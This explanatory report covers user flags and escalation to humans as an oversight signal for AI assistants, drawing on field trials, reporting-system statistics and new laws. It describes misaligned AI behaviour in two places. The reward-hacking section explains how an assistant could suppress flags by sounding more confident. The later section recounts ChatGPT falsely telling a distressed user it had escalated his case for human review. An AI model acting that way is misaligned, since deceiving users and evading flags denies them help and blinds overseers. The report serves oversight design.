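# User-triggered escalation as an oversight signal for deployed AI assistants

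## What user-triggered escalation is and what it can measure

User-triggered escalation is a feature of some AI assistants that lets users send a question to a person when the assistant answers it poorly. In April 2019, for example, someone in Dharavi, a large informal settlement in Mumbai, asked a public smart speaker "Who is playing today?" The speaker ran the Hindi version of Google's voice assistant, which had no useful answer. The user pressed "No" at the prompt "Did this answer your question?", then "0" to send the question to a person. That person worked out that the question was about cricket and replied that Rajasthan Royals were playing Chennai Super Kings. *An Honest Conversation* (Reitmaier, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) describes the field trial in which this exchange took place.

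From those two button presses, the user got a cricket fixture and the people running the speaker got a record of a question the assistant had failed on. An operator (the organisation that runs an assistant, whether or not it built the underlying model) that collects thousands of such records can start to see where the assistant goes wrong in real use.

In this report, a flag is a user's act of marking one AI answer as unsatisfactory. User-triggered escalation is a flag that sends the answer to a human for review or for a new answer, at the user's choice. A failure is an answer that a competent reviewer with the relevant facts would judge wrong, harmful or useless. The user's opinion doesn't determine whether an answer is a failure, because people sometimes dislike correct answers or like wrong ones.

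### Ratings, hand-overs and expert checks

Many chat assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is a flag, but it brings the user nothing in return, and often nobody looks at the answer. Operators tend to count these ratings in bulk. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on a faulty update, lists them among the aggregate figures the company checks when it tries out a new model on a small group of users. Users rarely press the buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, 372 users took about 36,000 turns over nine weeks and rated roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. Users have more reason to flag an answer if doing so gets them a second one.

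In model-triggered escalation, the assistant or the software around it starts the hand-over. *Time to Transfer* (2020) describes a typical version, in which software monitors a customer-service chat, predicts when the chatbot will fail or when the customer is becoming upset, and passes the conversation to a human agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that Alibaba ran with a similar system. The software handed chats to human workers when it hit a technical limit or when the customer's mood had soured, and workers could also step in unprompted. Chats handed over for emotional reasons ran 40.8% longer than comparable chats that humans handled from the start, and the workers were much less successful at restoring service quality. Chats where workers stepped in unprompted ran only 9.5% longer. Some of that gap may reflect which chats the workers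 picked, but it suggests that a trigger based on visible anger fires late. The study has no separate category for customers who asked for a person.

Software and users catch different failures. Software can escalate when it finds no document to answer from, but it is less likely to do so when the assistant gives a fluent, confident and wrong answer. A user who knows the answer is wrong may then be the only one able to object. However, a user unfamiliar with the topic may accept a bad answer that a simple confidence check would have stopped.

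Some health chatbots avoid relying on either by having doctors check every answer. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes one for eye patients. (That system also has an "escalation" step, but the software starts it, not the patient, by passing an answer to a second doctor if the first has not checked it within three hours.) This gives the operator a verdict on every answer, including those that users did not escalate. But if the assistant is reasonably good, the experts spend most of their time on answers that were fine.

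### Repairing one answer and learning about the model

A channel that repairs individual answers often doesn't show the operator how the assistant behaves overall. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should hand work to each other, describes a scenario in which a 500-person company runs an internal question-answering bot. The bot handles about 70% of questions adequately and sends the rest to specialists. An employee asks whether parental leave covers adoption. The bot finds no answer, someone in HR replies by email, and the employee is satisfied. Three weeks later, a different employee asks the same question, and the bot is no better prepared to answer it.

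The model triggered the escalation in this case, but a user's flag can go to waste in the same way. The proposed remedy is to add HR's answer to the bot's knowledge base. That fixes the adoption leave question, but the company still doesn't know how often the bot is wrong about other things, or whether last month's software update made it worse.

A reporting system's results depend heavily on what its operator sets out to do with the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau with VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. The Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that has come out of patterns in the database, even though academics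 have found troubling ones. They conclude that the focus on settling individual complaints is a design choice and that the data could support more.

VAERS staff, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often for a given vaccine, and they treat any single report as weak evidence. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and at first discussed it as a problem for all patients. Researchers had to analyse the pooled reports before it became clear that the raised risk was limited to younger men.

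Repair and measurement require different things from the same channel. Repair requires a way to reach the user and a second answer that is correct and quick. If the original answer was fine, little harm is done, since the user gets confirmation from a person. Measurement requires the flagged answer, the conversation around it, the model version, and a count of the unflagged answers. The count matters because thirty flags in a week could be excellent or terrible, depending on whether the assistant gave a million answers or a hundred.

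Operators can sometimes learn of a fault from public complaints, without a formal channel. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after users mocked and criticised it online. But as Dai and colleagues point out, that fault seemed to affect everybody and made for entertaining posts. A failure that affects only a small group of users, and that nobody would share for fun, is unlikely to surface this way.

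### From failure to flag

Suppose the HR bot does answer a question about adoption leave, but wrongly tells an employee that she has no entitlement. For the company to learn of the error through its flagging channel, she first has to notice it. She may well not, since she asked because she didn't know the answer. If she does have doubts, she has to think reporting them is worth the effort, when phoning HR might be quicker. Then she has to find the channel and be able to use it, which she may not manage if she mistakes the button under the answer for another rating button that nobody acts on. Finally, a reviewer has to read her report.

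Epidemiologists deal with a very similar chain. Disease-surveillance guidance from the CDC, the US public-health agency, sets out what has to happen before a case enters the statistics: someone has the disease, the case comes to medical attention, a clinician diagnoses it correctly, and somebody reports it. The guidance also lists what makes people willing to take part, including how long reporting takes compared with the time they have, whether their privacy is protected, and whether they hear anything back. An operator could usefully go through that list before launching a flag button.

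For AI answers, the chain up to the moment of flagging looks like this:

P(failure flagged) = P(failure) × P(notice given failure) × P(report given notice)

The left-hand side is the chance that a randomly chosen answer is a failure and that its user notices and flags it. The last factor covers both the user's willingness and ability to report. Review happens after flagging, so if reviewers read only half of the flags, the operator learns of only half of the flagged failures.

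Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of questions, and users notice 40% of the failures and report half of those they notice. Then 2% of all answers are failures that users flag (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02). A better button, a friendlier prompt and a faster reply can all raise the share of noticed failures that users report. But even if users reported every failure they noticed, 60% of failures would still go unreported because users took them for good answers.

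The formula is a simplification. A user might flag an answer because she finds it curt, without realising that it is also wrong, so the operator catches the failure by luck. More importantly, users flag good answers too, and these flags are in addition to the 2%.

### Flag sensitivity and flag precision

Two measures of how well a channel works are flag sensitivity, the share of all failures that users flag, and flag precision, the share of flagged answers that reviewers confirm as failures. Both have direct counterparts in guidance from the CDC, which calls flag precision "predictive value positive". The table continues the example with 1,000 answers. It assumes that users also flag 10 of the 900 good answers, and that reviewers read every flag and judge it correctly.

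| | Failures | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 890 | 970 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Flag sensitivity here is 20% (20 out of 100), and flag precision is about 67% (20 out of 30). The 80 failures in the second row are unreported.

Precision matters mainly because low precision wastes effort. Reviewers spend their time on good answers, and a burst of mistaken flags can lead the operator to investigate a problem that does not exist. The operator can measure precision by having people review only the flagged answers. Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the operator normally sees only the top row of the table. A far worse assistant might fail on 400 answers out of 1,000, with users flagging just 20 of those failures along with 10 good answers. The top row would still show 30 flags, 20 of them confirmed, so an operator who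 read every flag carefully could not tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 40%.

The algebra makes plain what is missing. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, model a reporting system by splitting reports into those from people who suffered the harm in question and those from people who did not. Applied to flags, with f for the failure rate, s for flag sensitivity and g for the share of good answers that users flag, the split gives:

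flag rate = s × f + g × (1 − f)

and therefore, as long as users flag failures more readily than good answers:

f = (flag rate − g) ÷ (s − g)

In the table, the flag rate is 3%, s is 20% and g is 10 out of 900, or about 1.1%, which together give the failure rate of 10%. But an operator who has only the flags knows neither s nor g, and the paper states that reporting data alone cannot supply these rates. The CDC likewise notes that measuring sensitivity usually requires data from outside the reporting system. For an AI assistant, the obvious outside source is a random audit, in which experts review randomly chosen answers, whether or not anyone flagged them.

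Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common failures are. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails on only 10 answers in 1,000, and users flag failures and good answers at the same rates as before. They flag 2 of the 10 failures and about 11 of the 990 good answers, so precision drops from 67% to 15%. A manager who looked only at precision might decide that users had become careless, even though it dropped because the assistant now fails much less often.

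According to the CDC, a surveillance system with low sensitivity can still be useful for following trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. If an assistant's failures double from 100 to 200 and users keep flagging a fifth of them, flagged failures double from 20 to 40, and the operator has good reason to investigate. But sensitivity is hard to keep constant. In public health, publicity about a disease or a change in how officials collect reports can change the number of reported cases even when the disease itself hasn't changed. For an assistant, a redesigned button, a news story about AI errors, or an influx of new users who know less about the subject could change the share of failures that users flag.

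That last possibility is a selection effect, a distortion caused by the users who flag and the answers they flag not being typical of all users and answers. If experienced staff flag often and newcomers rarely do, the operator will hear mostly about the failures that experienced staff run into.

### Reward models and reward hacking

Besides treating flags as evidence, operators can use them to train the assistant through a reward model, which is a model trained to predict a score, such as the chance of a thumbs-up. Developers need one because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, so that it can score new answers without them. The developers then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This reinforces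 whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, summarises the cause: OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers with such creatures in them.

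Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It is possible because most scores are stand-ins for the real goal. In Rogero's example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation. He also recounts an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which looked like a grasp to the human observer.

Flags can be gamed in the same way. If training rewards an assistant for drawing fewer flags, it would ideally improve its score by failing less often. But the score improves just as much if users notice fewer failures, or notice them and don't report them. Flag suppression is reward hacking in which flags fall for either of these reasons while failures do not fall. In the example above, an assistant that learned to sound more confident might cut the share of failures that users notice from 40% to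 20%. Flagged failures would then drop from 20 to 10 per 1,000 answers, although there would still be 100 failures.

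## Building the path from a complaint to a human answer

An operator who wants such a channel must first decide whether to ask users about every answer or wait for them to complain. The operator then has to decide how many button presses a complaint takes, what material the reviewer gets, how the reply reaches the user, and what to tell users about who is listening. TalkBack, the Dharavi speaker, is a good example because Reitmaier and colleagues counted the people who dropped out at almost every stage.

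### The TalkBack trial

The researchers put ten speakers in local shops, including a stationery store and a milk shop, for 25 days. Users who rejected the machine's answer and pressed "0" for a person, as in the cricket example, got a four-digit number. Ten people elsewhere in Mumbai, most of them college students, chose questions from a shared pool in a phone app and recorded spoken answers. To hear the answer, the user had to return to any of the ten speakers and enter the number.

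| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4,018 | |
| Answers that users rated bad | 1,596 | 40% of questions asked |
| Questions that users sent to a person | 1,132 | 71% of bad ratings |
| Intelligible questions among those sent | 760 | 67% of questions sent |
| Relevant human answers | 642 | 84% of intelligible questions |
| Questions whose human answer someone heard | 187 | 17% of questions sent |

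Users rated another 1,366 answers (34%) good and left 1,056 (26%) unrated.

The human answers were much better than the ones they replaced. Of the 760 intelligible questions, the human answerers gave a relevant reply to 642 and an irrelevant one to 16, and said they didn't know the answer to the other 102. Google's assistant had given a relevant reply to only 143 of the same questions, or 19%. The comparison is unfair to the assistant, because the set contains only answers that users had already rejected. In an earlier trial in Dharavi, the researchers judged 41% of the machine's answers relevant.

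Across the whole channel, however, users rated 1,596 answers bad and received a human reply to only 187 of those questions, about 12%.

### Asking every time or waiting for the user

TalkBack asked for a rating after every answer and got one for 74% of them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, developers weren't asked for ratings and gave them for 0.6% of turns. Being asked presumably explains much of that gap, although the settings differ in other ways. Someone asking a novel machine in a shop a single question has more reason to give a rating than a programmer in the middle of a long chat.

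Prompting also collects positive ratings. With only a complaint button, an operator can't tell a satisfied user from one who has given up. TalkBack reduced that uncertainty, but its prompt expired after 15 seconds and 1,056 answers went unrated. An operator shouldn't count the people who received those answers as satisfied, because nobody knows whether they were content or bored, or had already left the shop.

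People tire of being asked, though, and some will press whatever makes the question go away. A prompt after every turn would be too much in a chat with dozens of turns. A reasonable compromise is a permanent button under every answer, plus a prompt on a small random share of them. An assistant that gives 50,000 answers a week could prompt on one in 50 and still ask 1,000 times.

The operator has to record which answers carried a rating prompt, or a change in how often the prompt appears will look like a change in quality. The operator also has to choose those answers at random. If the prompt appears only on answers the software flags as suspicious, the ratings will describe only those answers.

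### One press or two

TalkBack separated the complaint ("No") from the request for a person ("0"). In 464 cases, 29% of the bad ratings, the user complained but did not ask for a person. Reitmaier and colleagues treat these as decisions not to let a stranger listen, and they consider the share substantial because the users had just asked their questions aloud in a shop. Some of these users may instead have walked away, since this prompt also expired after 15 seconds.

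If "No" had automatically sent the question to a person, the answerers would have received 464 more questions, a 41% increase, and some would have come from people who did not want a stranger to hear their questions. The operator would have lost all 464 complaints if asking for a person had been the only way to complain.

Both problems go away if the first press saves a flag and the second sends it to a person. The operator then has a record of the dissatisfaction even when the user doesn't want to wait for a reply, and no question reaches a person without the user expecting it.

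The user should not have to do anything else between the two presses. Operators like to ask for a reason, which helps the reviewer, but a compulsory text box will put off people who are in a hurry and is hardest on those who find typing difficult. An optional form can ask for the reason after the user has sent the question.

### What the reviewer gets to work with

TalkBack's answerers received 372 recordings that were blank, full of background noise or unintelligible, a third of everything that reached them. In interviews afterwards, they said that listening to empty audio was demotivating and that answering the same questions repeatedly was tiring.

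Software could catch many of these recordings before sending them, by checking for speech and asking the user to repeat the question while they are still there. The text equivalent is an empty or half-finished message. The operator should still count these cases before filtering them out, because someone who asks a question over the noise of an alley and gets nonsense back has a real grievance, even if the microphone is at fault.

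They also greatly affect flag precision. If the researchers' judgements of relevance stand in for a reviewer's verdict, the machine had failed on 617 of the 760 intelligible questions, a precision of 81%. Measured against all 1,132 questions sent, precision is 55%. Operators who report precision need to state which total they used.

Other questions were audible but impossible to answer, such as "When is my exam?", which nobody can answer without knowing who is asking. The answerers also had trouble with questions about particular places in Dharavi, because many businesses there have no online presence. The researchers' written guidance on how to look things up and respond to inaudible questions helped the answerers, as did a video showing how people used the speaker.

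For a chat assistant, the reviewer needs the conversation that led up to the flagged answer, the answer exactly as the user saw it, and any documents the assistant drew on. If the assistant looked something up in a customer's account, the reviewer needs to see the same record to tell whether the answer was right. The system should attach the model version automatically, since no user will know it.

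However, sending more context also exposes more of the user's private information to the reviewer. A user who mentioned a medical problem ten turns earlier may decide not to flag a wrong answer about train tickets if the flag sends the whole conversation. Showing users what will be sent and letting them remove earlier turns gives the reviewer less information, but it probably brings in flags that users would otherwise not send.

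### Getting the reply back

People waited 55 minutes on average for a human answer. The fastest answer took 30 seconds, and the slowest took more than ten and a half hours because the person had asked late in the evening. Shopkeepers told the researchers that even ten minutes was too long.

Users tried to collect an answer 822 times, and 431 of those attempts failed because nobody had recorded the answer yet. One person tried after 19 seconds. For 137 questions, someone came back at least once but never heard the answer. For another 808, nobody tried to collect it. The trial can't show why. Some people probably lost the number, and others probably didn't think the answer was worth a second trip. Children asked 61% of the questions sent on, and they may have been playing.

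In the researchers' earlier trial, some speakers had no machine answers and sent every question straight to a person, and users collected 45% of the replies, compared with 17% with TalkBack. Reitmaier and colleagues suggest that people who have just had an instant answer, even a useless one, are less willing to wait for a better one. If that is right, an operator who adds human review to a fast assistant should expect its users to be less patient than those of a service that was always slow.

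TalkBack could not contact its users, so they had to come back for their answers. An operator that has an account or phone number for the user can send the reply instead, which avoids the second trip and the failed attempts. On a shared phone, other people may read the message, so it is safer to send only a notification that a reply is ready. TalkBack's four-digit number is worth keeping as an option because it let people ask without identifying themselves.

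Whichever route a complaint takes, the user should get a realistic estimate of when a reply will come, such as tomorrow morning. They can then get on with something else instead of checking repeatedly and eventually giving up.

### Staffing the queue

How quickly the reply comes depends on how many people are there to write it. Suppose an assistant gives 50,000 answers a week, users flag 2% of them and send every flag on to a person, and a reviewer spends six minutes on each:

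50,000 × 0.02 × 6 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

If each reviewer manages 30 hours of actual reviewing a week, the operator needs between three and four reviewers. The total depends on decisions made earlier in the chain. A more prominent button that raised the flag rate to 5% would increase the work to 250 hours. If users sent on only 71% of their flags, as in Dharavi, the work would take 71 hours. If a third of the flags were empty and took one minute each to dismiss, the original 100 hours would fall to about 72.

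If a channel has only enough reviewers for the average flow of flags, users wait longest when the assistant is performing worst. A weekly total doesn't show this. Suppose 1,000 flags a week arrive evenly over 50 opening hours. That is 20 an hour, which two reviewers can just keep up with if each handles ten. If a faulty update doubles the rate to 40 for one hour, 20 flags are waiting at the end of it, and the last person in line has another hour to wait. The backlog remains until flags slow down or someone else helps, because the normal flow already takes all of the reviewers' time.

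TalkBack's answerers fitted questions in around the rest of their day, and nobody in particular was responsible for the next one. This, rather than volume, probably made the system slow, since 1,132 questions over 25 days is about 45 a day, or four or five for each answerer. For the second version, the researchers let answerers sign in and out and assigned each question to a named person.

An operator who can pay for only half the staff hours needed to answer every flag should tell users that not every flag will get a personal reply, and decide openly which ones will. Letting the queue grow until people stop asking also reduces the workload, but the operator then loses the flags as a source of oversight.

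### Replaying stored answers

Many questions come up repeatedly, so Reitmaier and colleagues tried reusing the human answers when they returned to Dharavi with a second version of TalkBack, five months after the first trial. When a user pressed "No", the speaker searched the 4,543 questions that people had asked in earlier trials and played the human answer to the closest match, introducing it as "a previous, related answer". If that didn't help, the user could hear up to two more before the speaker offered to send the question to a person. An unusually heavy monsoon ruined many of the microphones, and the researchers got 12 days of usable data and 1,042 questions.

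The speaker found a stored answer for 363 questions. Users rated 123 of these answers good (34%) and 167 bad (46%), and left 73 unrated. A researcher who compared the questions and answers judged only 99 of the 363 answers relevant (27%). One user asked how many people had died in Azamgarh, a city in northern India, and heard the date of Gandhi's death, because the stored question also contained the word "die".

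The users and the researcher disagreed mostly about answers the users had rated as good. The researcher agreed with 78% of the users' bad ratings but only 36% of their good ones. Reitmaier and colleagues think some regular users may have pressed "Yes" simply to end the exchange. The gap could also arise because the transcripts the researcher worked from misstated what users asked, or because users were pleased with answers the researcher didn't consider relevant. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a "Yes" as proof of a good answer when pressing it is also the quickest way to end the exchange.

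The stored answers also seem to have discouraged people from asking a person. Only 18% went on to do so in the second trial, compared with 71% in the first. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a stored answer had already satisfied some users in the second trial. But the person who asked about Azamgarh gave up after two useless answers, although a person would very likely have been able to help.

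An operator who looked only at how many questions reached its staff would have called this a success. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how companies buy customer service bots based on that measure, which the industry calls "containment". A customer who closes the chat in frustration counts as contained, just like one who got what they wanted.

Stored answers can still save time if users are offered a person alongside the first stored answer instead of only after the third. Reitmaier and colleagues also propose removing outdated answers and giving the collection to the people who answer questions, so that they don't have to record the same reply again. One of them would then check that a stored answer fits the question before the user hears it.

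### Telling users who will listen

In 2019, journalists reported that people working for Amazon, Apple and Google were listening to smart speaker recordings, which most owners had not known. TalkBack's designers wanted to make human involvement clear to users. Drawings on and above the speaker showed that a question went to Google's assistant first and to a person only if the user chose, and the spoken prompts matched the drawings.

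The researchers did not listen to any of the 2,886 questions that users had not sent to a person. They also decided not to ask for permission afterwards, because asking users to share a recording they had just declined to send would have given them reason to distrust the box.

Because of that decision, nobody knows how many of the 1,366 answers that users rated good were wrong, so the trial can't measure unreported failures. An operator that wants to run random audits can't make the same promise. It has to tell users that staff may read any conversation to check quality, and that pressing the button guarantees that someone will read this one and reply. It should say so at launch, because explaining it after a newspaper has found out is much harder.

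A good notice is short and specific. From "Someone on our support team will read this conversation and reply by noon tomorrow", the user learns who will see the conversation and when to expect an answer. "Your feedback helps us improve" commits the operator to nothing, and leaves the user unsure whether anyone will read the complaint. If the operator also wants to train the model on flagged conversations, it should offer that as a separate choice, because a user may want an answer from a person without wanting the conversation used for training.

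### When the assistant claims to have escalated

A carefully worded notice is of little use if the assistant contradicts it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines a case in which this happened. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in spring 2025, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised this was a delusion, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it immediately.

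ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. Brooks was sceptical and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT answered that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked about his report a few hours later, ChatGPT told him the conversation was "marked for human review" as a serious incident.

None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler mentions another user who, like Brooks, was in distress and was misled into believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages on to OpenAI's executives.

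Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and offered to send the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he asked for someone on the safety or legal team, he got a general message about chatbots making things up, which advised him to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote a third time and attached excerpts, but again nobody addressed the details. Adler grants that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that many of its support staff have no training for users in crisis. Still, Brooks had noticed a grave failure and worked hard to report it, and neither route got him a response that addressed it.

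The false claim deceives someone who may be relying on help that isn't coming. A user who believes the report has gone in also has no reason to look for a real way to make one, so the flag is lost. Brooks found the support address only because he didn't trust what he had read. Users who believed the claim would be missing from any count of flags.

An assistant must state truthfully what its escalation channel does, or admit that it has none. Adler recommends giving the assistant an up-to-date list of its own features and testing regularly whether it describes them honestly. Both steps are sensible, but they still depend on the model producing the right words every time.

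It's safer for the escalation software, rather than the model, to confirm that a complaint has been reported. The software can display the confirmation, with a reference number, once the message has reached the queue. The operator can then search past conversations for claims by the model such as "I've reported this" and compare them with the queue. Any claim without a matching entry is a failure, and it also identifies a user who wanted to complain and was stopped. A user who types "report this" has flagged the answer as clearly as one who presses a button, so the simplest fix is for the software to recognise such requests and show the button.

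### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on customer service, where companies have an obvious motive to keep people away from their staff. On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rules would cover any company doing business in the city whose customer service is entirely or almost entirely automated. These companies would have to tell customers they are dealing with a machine, and could not keep sending them to irrelevant menus or giving them incorrect information. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation.

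The duty to provide a person is less strict than press coverage has made it sound. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a requirement to connect people to a human quickly if the chatbot can't help. In Brinsa's account of the text, a company that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rule, but could try to rebut that presumption. The standard option is a single step, such as pressing "0" or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback within a stated time.

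TalkBack's second version gives up to three stored answers before it offers a person, so it would fit badly with a single-step rule. A company that liked the design could keep it and add a direct route to a person.

The proposal would also make companies keep records. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, the same commentary on Brinsa's own site, they would have to count conversations that ended without a single-step transfer and conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would help in estimating unreported failures, because a customer who comes back within three days may well have had a bad answer the first time. The logs would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person solved the problem.

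These rules are not yet in force. The city scheduled a hearing for November 19, and Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) reports that the comment period ends on December 18, so the text may still change.

California has gone further and passed a statute. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of the request, or to schedule an appointment. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, adds that the appointment must fall within one business day and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue.

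The statute's definition of "services" excludes those with a free version and an option to pay, so general chat assistants of that kind probably fall outside it. An earlier draft would also have required companies to keep a complaint process for customers who couldn't reach anyone, but the summary of the final version contains no such duty.

Neither text would oblige a company to find out why the chatbot failed. To use these transfers as an oversight signal, the company would have to attach the chatbot's conversation to each one and have someone review it.

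The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with complaints and monitoring separately. Since August 2, 2026, Article 85 has allowed any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. The complaint goes to the regulator, not the operator, and must concern a breach of the Act, so a user could complain that a chatbot hid the fact that it was a machine but not that it gave the wrong train time. The Act does not require the operator of an ordinary assistant to put a complaint button under its answers.

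Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, to monitor the system after release by collecting and analysing data on its performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Some of the performance data may come from the organisations that use the system, which Article 26 requires to monitor how it operates and to inform the provider where relevant. User flags are another obvious source, but a provider that only waited for them would struggle to show that it was collecting data actively.

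Providers have some time to prepare. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in uses such as those above, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

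## Which failures users notice and which they miss

A user who believes a wrong answer won't report it, even if the button works and the queue is fully staffed. How likely users are to notice a failure depends on what it takes to recognize it. Some failures are obvious on the screen, while others take medical training to spot or become apparent only a month later.

The table sorts failures on that basis. The categories overlap, since a wrong dose takes knowledge to recognise and also does its harm later.

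| Kind of failure | Example | What the user needs in order to notice | Is a flag likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible at once | No answer, an off-topic reply, the wrong language, code that won't run | To read the answer or try it out | Yes, if flagging is less trouble than asking again |
| Visible only with knowledge | A wrong dose, a missing warning about a drug interaction | Knowledge of the subject, and the confidence to trust it over the answer | Rarely, and mostly from experts |
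| Pleasant to receive | Flattery, agreement with a false belief | A reason to doubt something welcome | No, a thumbs-up is more likely |
| Harmful later | A drafted message that ends a friendship | To see the outcome and connect it with the answer | Sometimes, but late |
| Harmful to someone else | Wrong advice that a caseworker passes on to a client | To hear from the person harmed | Rarely |

A failure is easiest to notice when the user can test the answer without understanding it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who got an error message, pasted it back to the chatbot and received a corrected solution. For another student, the chatbot tried several times to repair the faulty code in an exercise, failed, and finally said that nothing was wrong with the code. A beginner can't easily dispute that, and may conclude that the exercise is at fault.

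Learners often face this problem because they are using the assistant to learn what they would need to know to check it. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, with Google's Gemini as their tutor. The researchers classified 1,170 of its replies in a classroom. In 555 of them, the tutor had a mistake to point out, and it missed 371, or two-thirds. It told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they were not.

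Omissions are even harder for users to notice. A relative who is a nurse might spot a wrong dose on the screen, but when a warning is missing, there is no text to object to.

### What caseworkers did with wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced professionals catch what beginners miss. They studied 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had four years of experience on average. The caseworkers help people apply for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food.

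Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100% by choosing in advance which suggestions would be right.

On average the chatbot helped. Caseworkers without it got 49% of the questions right, while those with a poor chatbot (53% to 73% accurate) got 57% and those with a very good one (96% to 100%) got 76%. But a single wrong suggestion had a severe effect. The next table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

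| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Three-quarters of caseworkers could answer the easy questions unaided, but only 30% did so after seeing a wrong suggestion. More than half of the people who knew enough to notice the failure therefore still gave a wrong answer.

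Caseworkers may do somewhat better in a real office, where they can open the policy manual. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Nobody's benefits depended on the answers, and 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully, although those who passed showed a similar pattern. The result for easy questions also comes from only four questions. Still, caseworkers are busy and distracted at work too, and the drop seems too large for these limitations to explain.

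Gosciak and colleagues also asked the caseworkers how accurate they thought the chatbot had been. The correlation between the caseworkers' estimates and the chatbot's actual accuracy was only 0.04, so an operator would learn very little about its assistant's quality by surveying such users.

The experiment had no flag button, but rejecting a suggestion is a reasonable stand-in for flagging it. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Suppose users flagged everything they rejected, and rejected 30% of right and wrong suggestions alike. The flag rate would then be 30% whether the chatbot was wrong almost half the time or never. The earlier formula for the failure rate would not work, because it divides by the difference between *s* and *g*, which would be zero.

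Real flags are probably more accurate than the experiment suggests. People are more likely to press a button when they feel sure, and the experiment had so few caseworkers at each accuracy level that it could have missed a modest difference. But an operator can't assume that its users flag failures more readily than good answers, even when they are professionals.

On some questions, people find the wrong answer more convincing than the right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants who saw an answer with no explanation or sources agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They were also more confident after a wrong answer and spent less time on it. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which they say probably explains the result. The finding suggests that users will rarely flag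 an error when an assistant repeats a common misconception, though it doesn't show that people generally prefer wrong answers.

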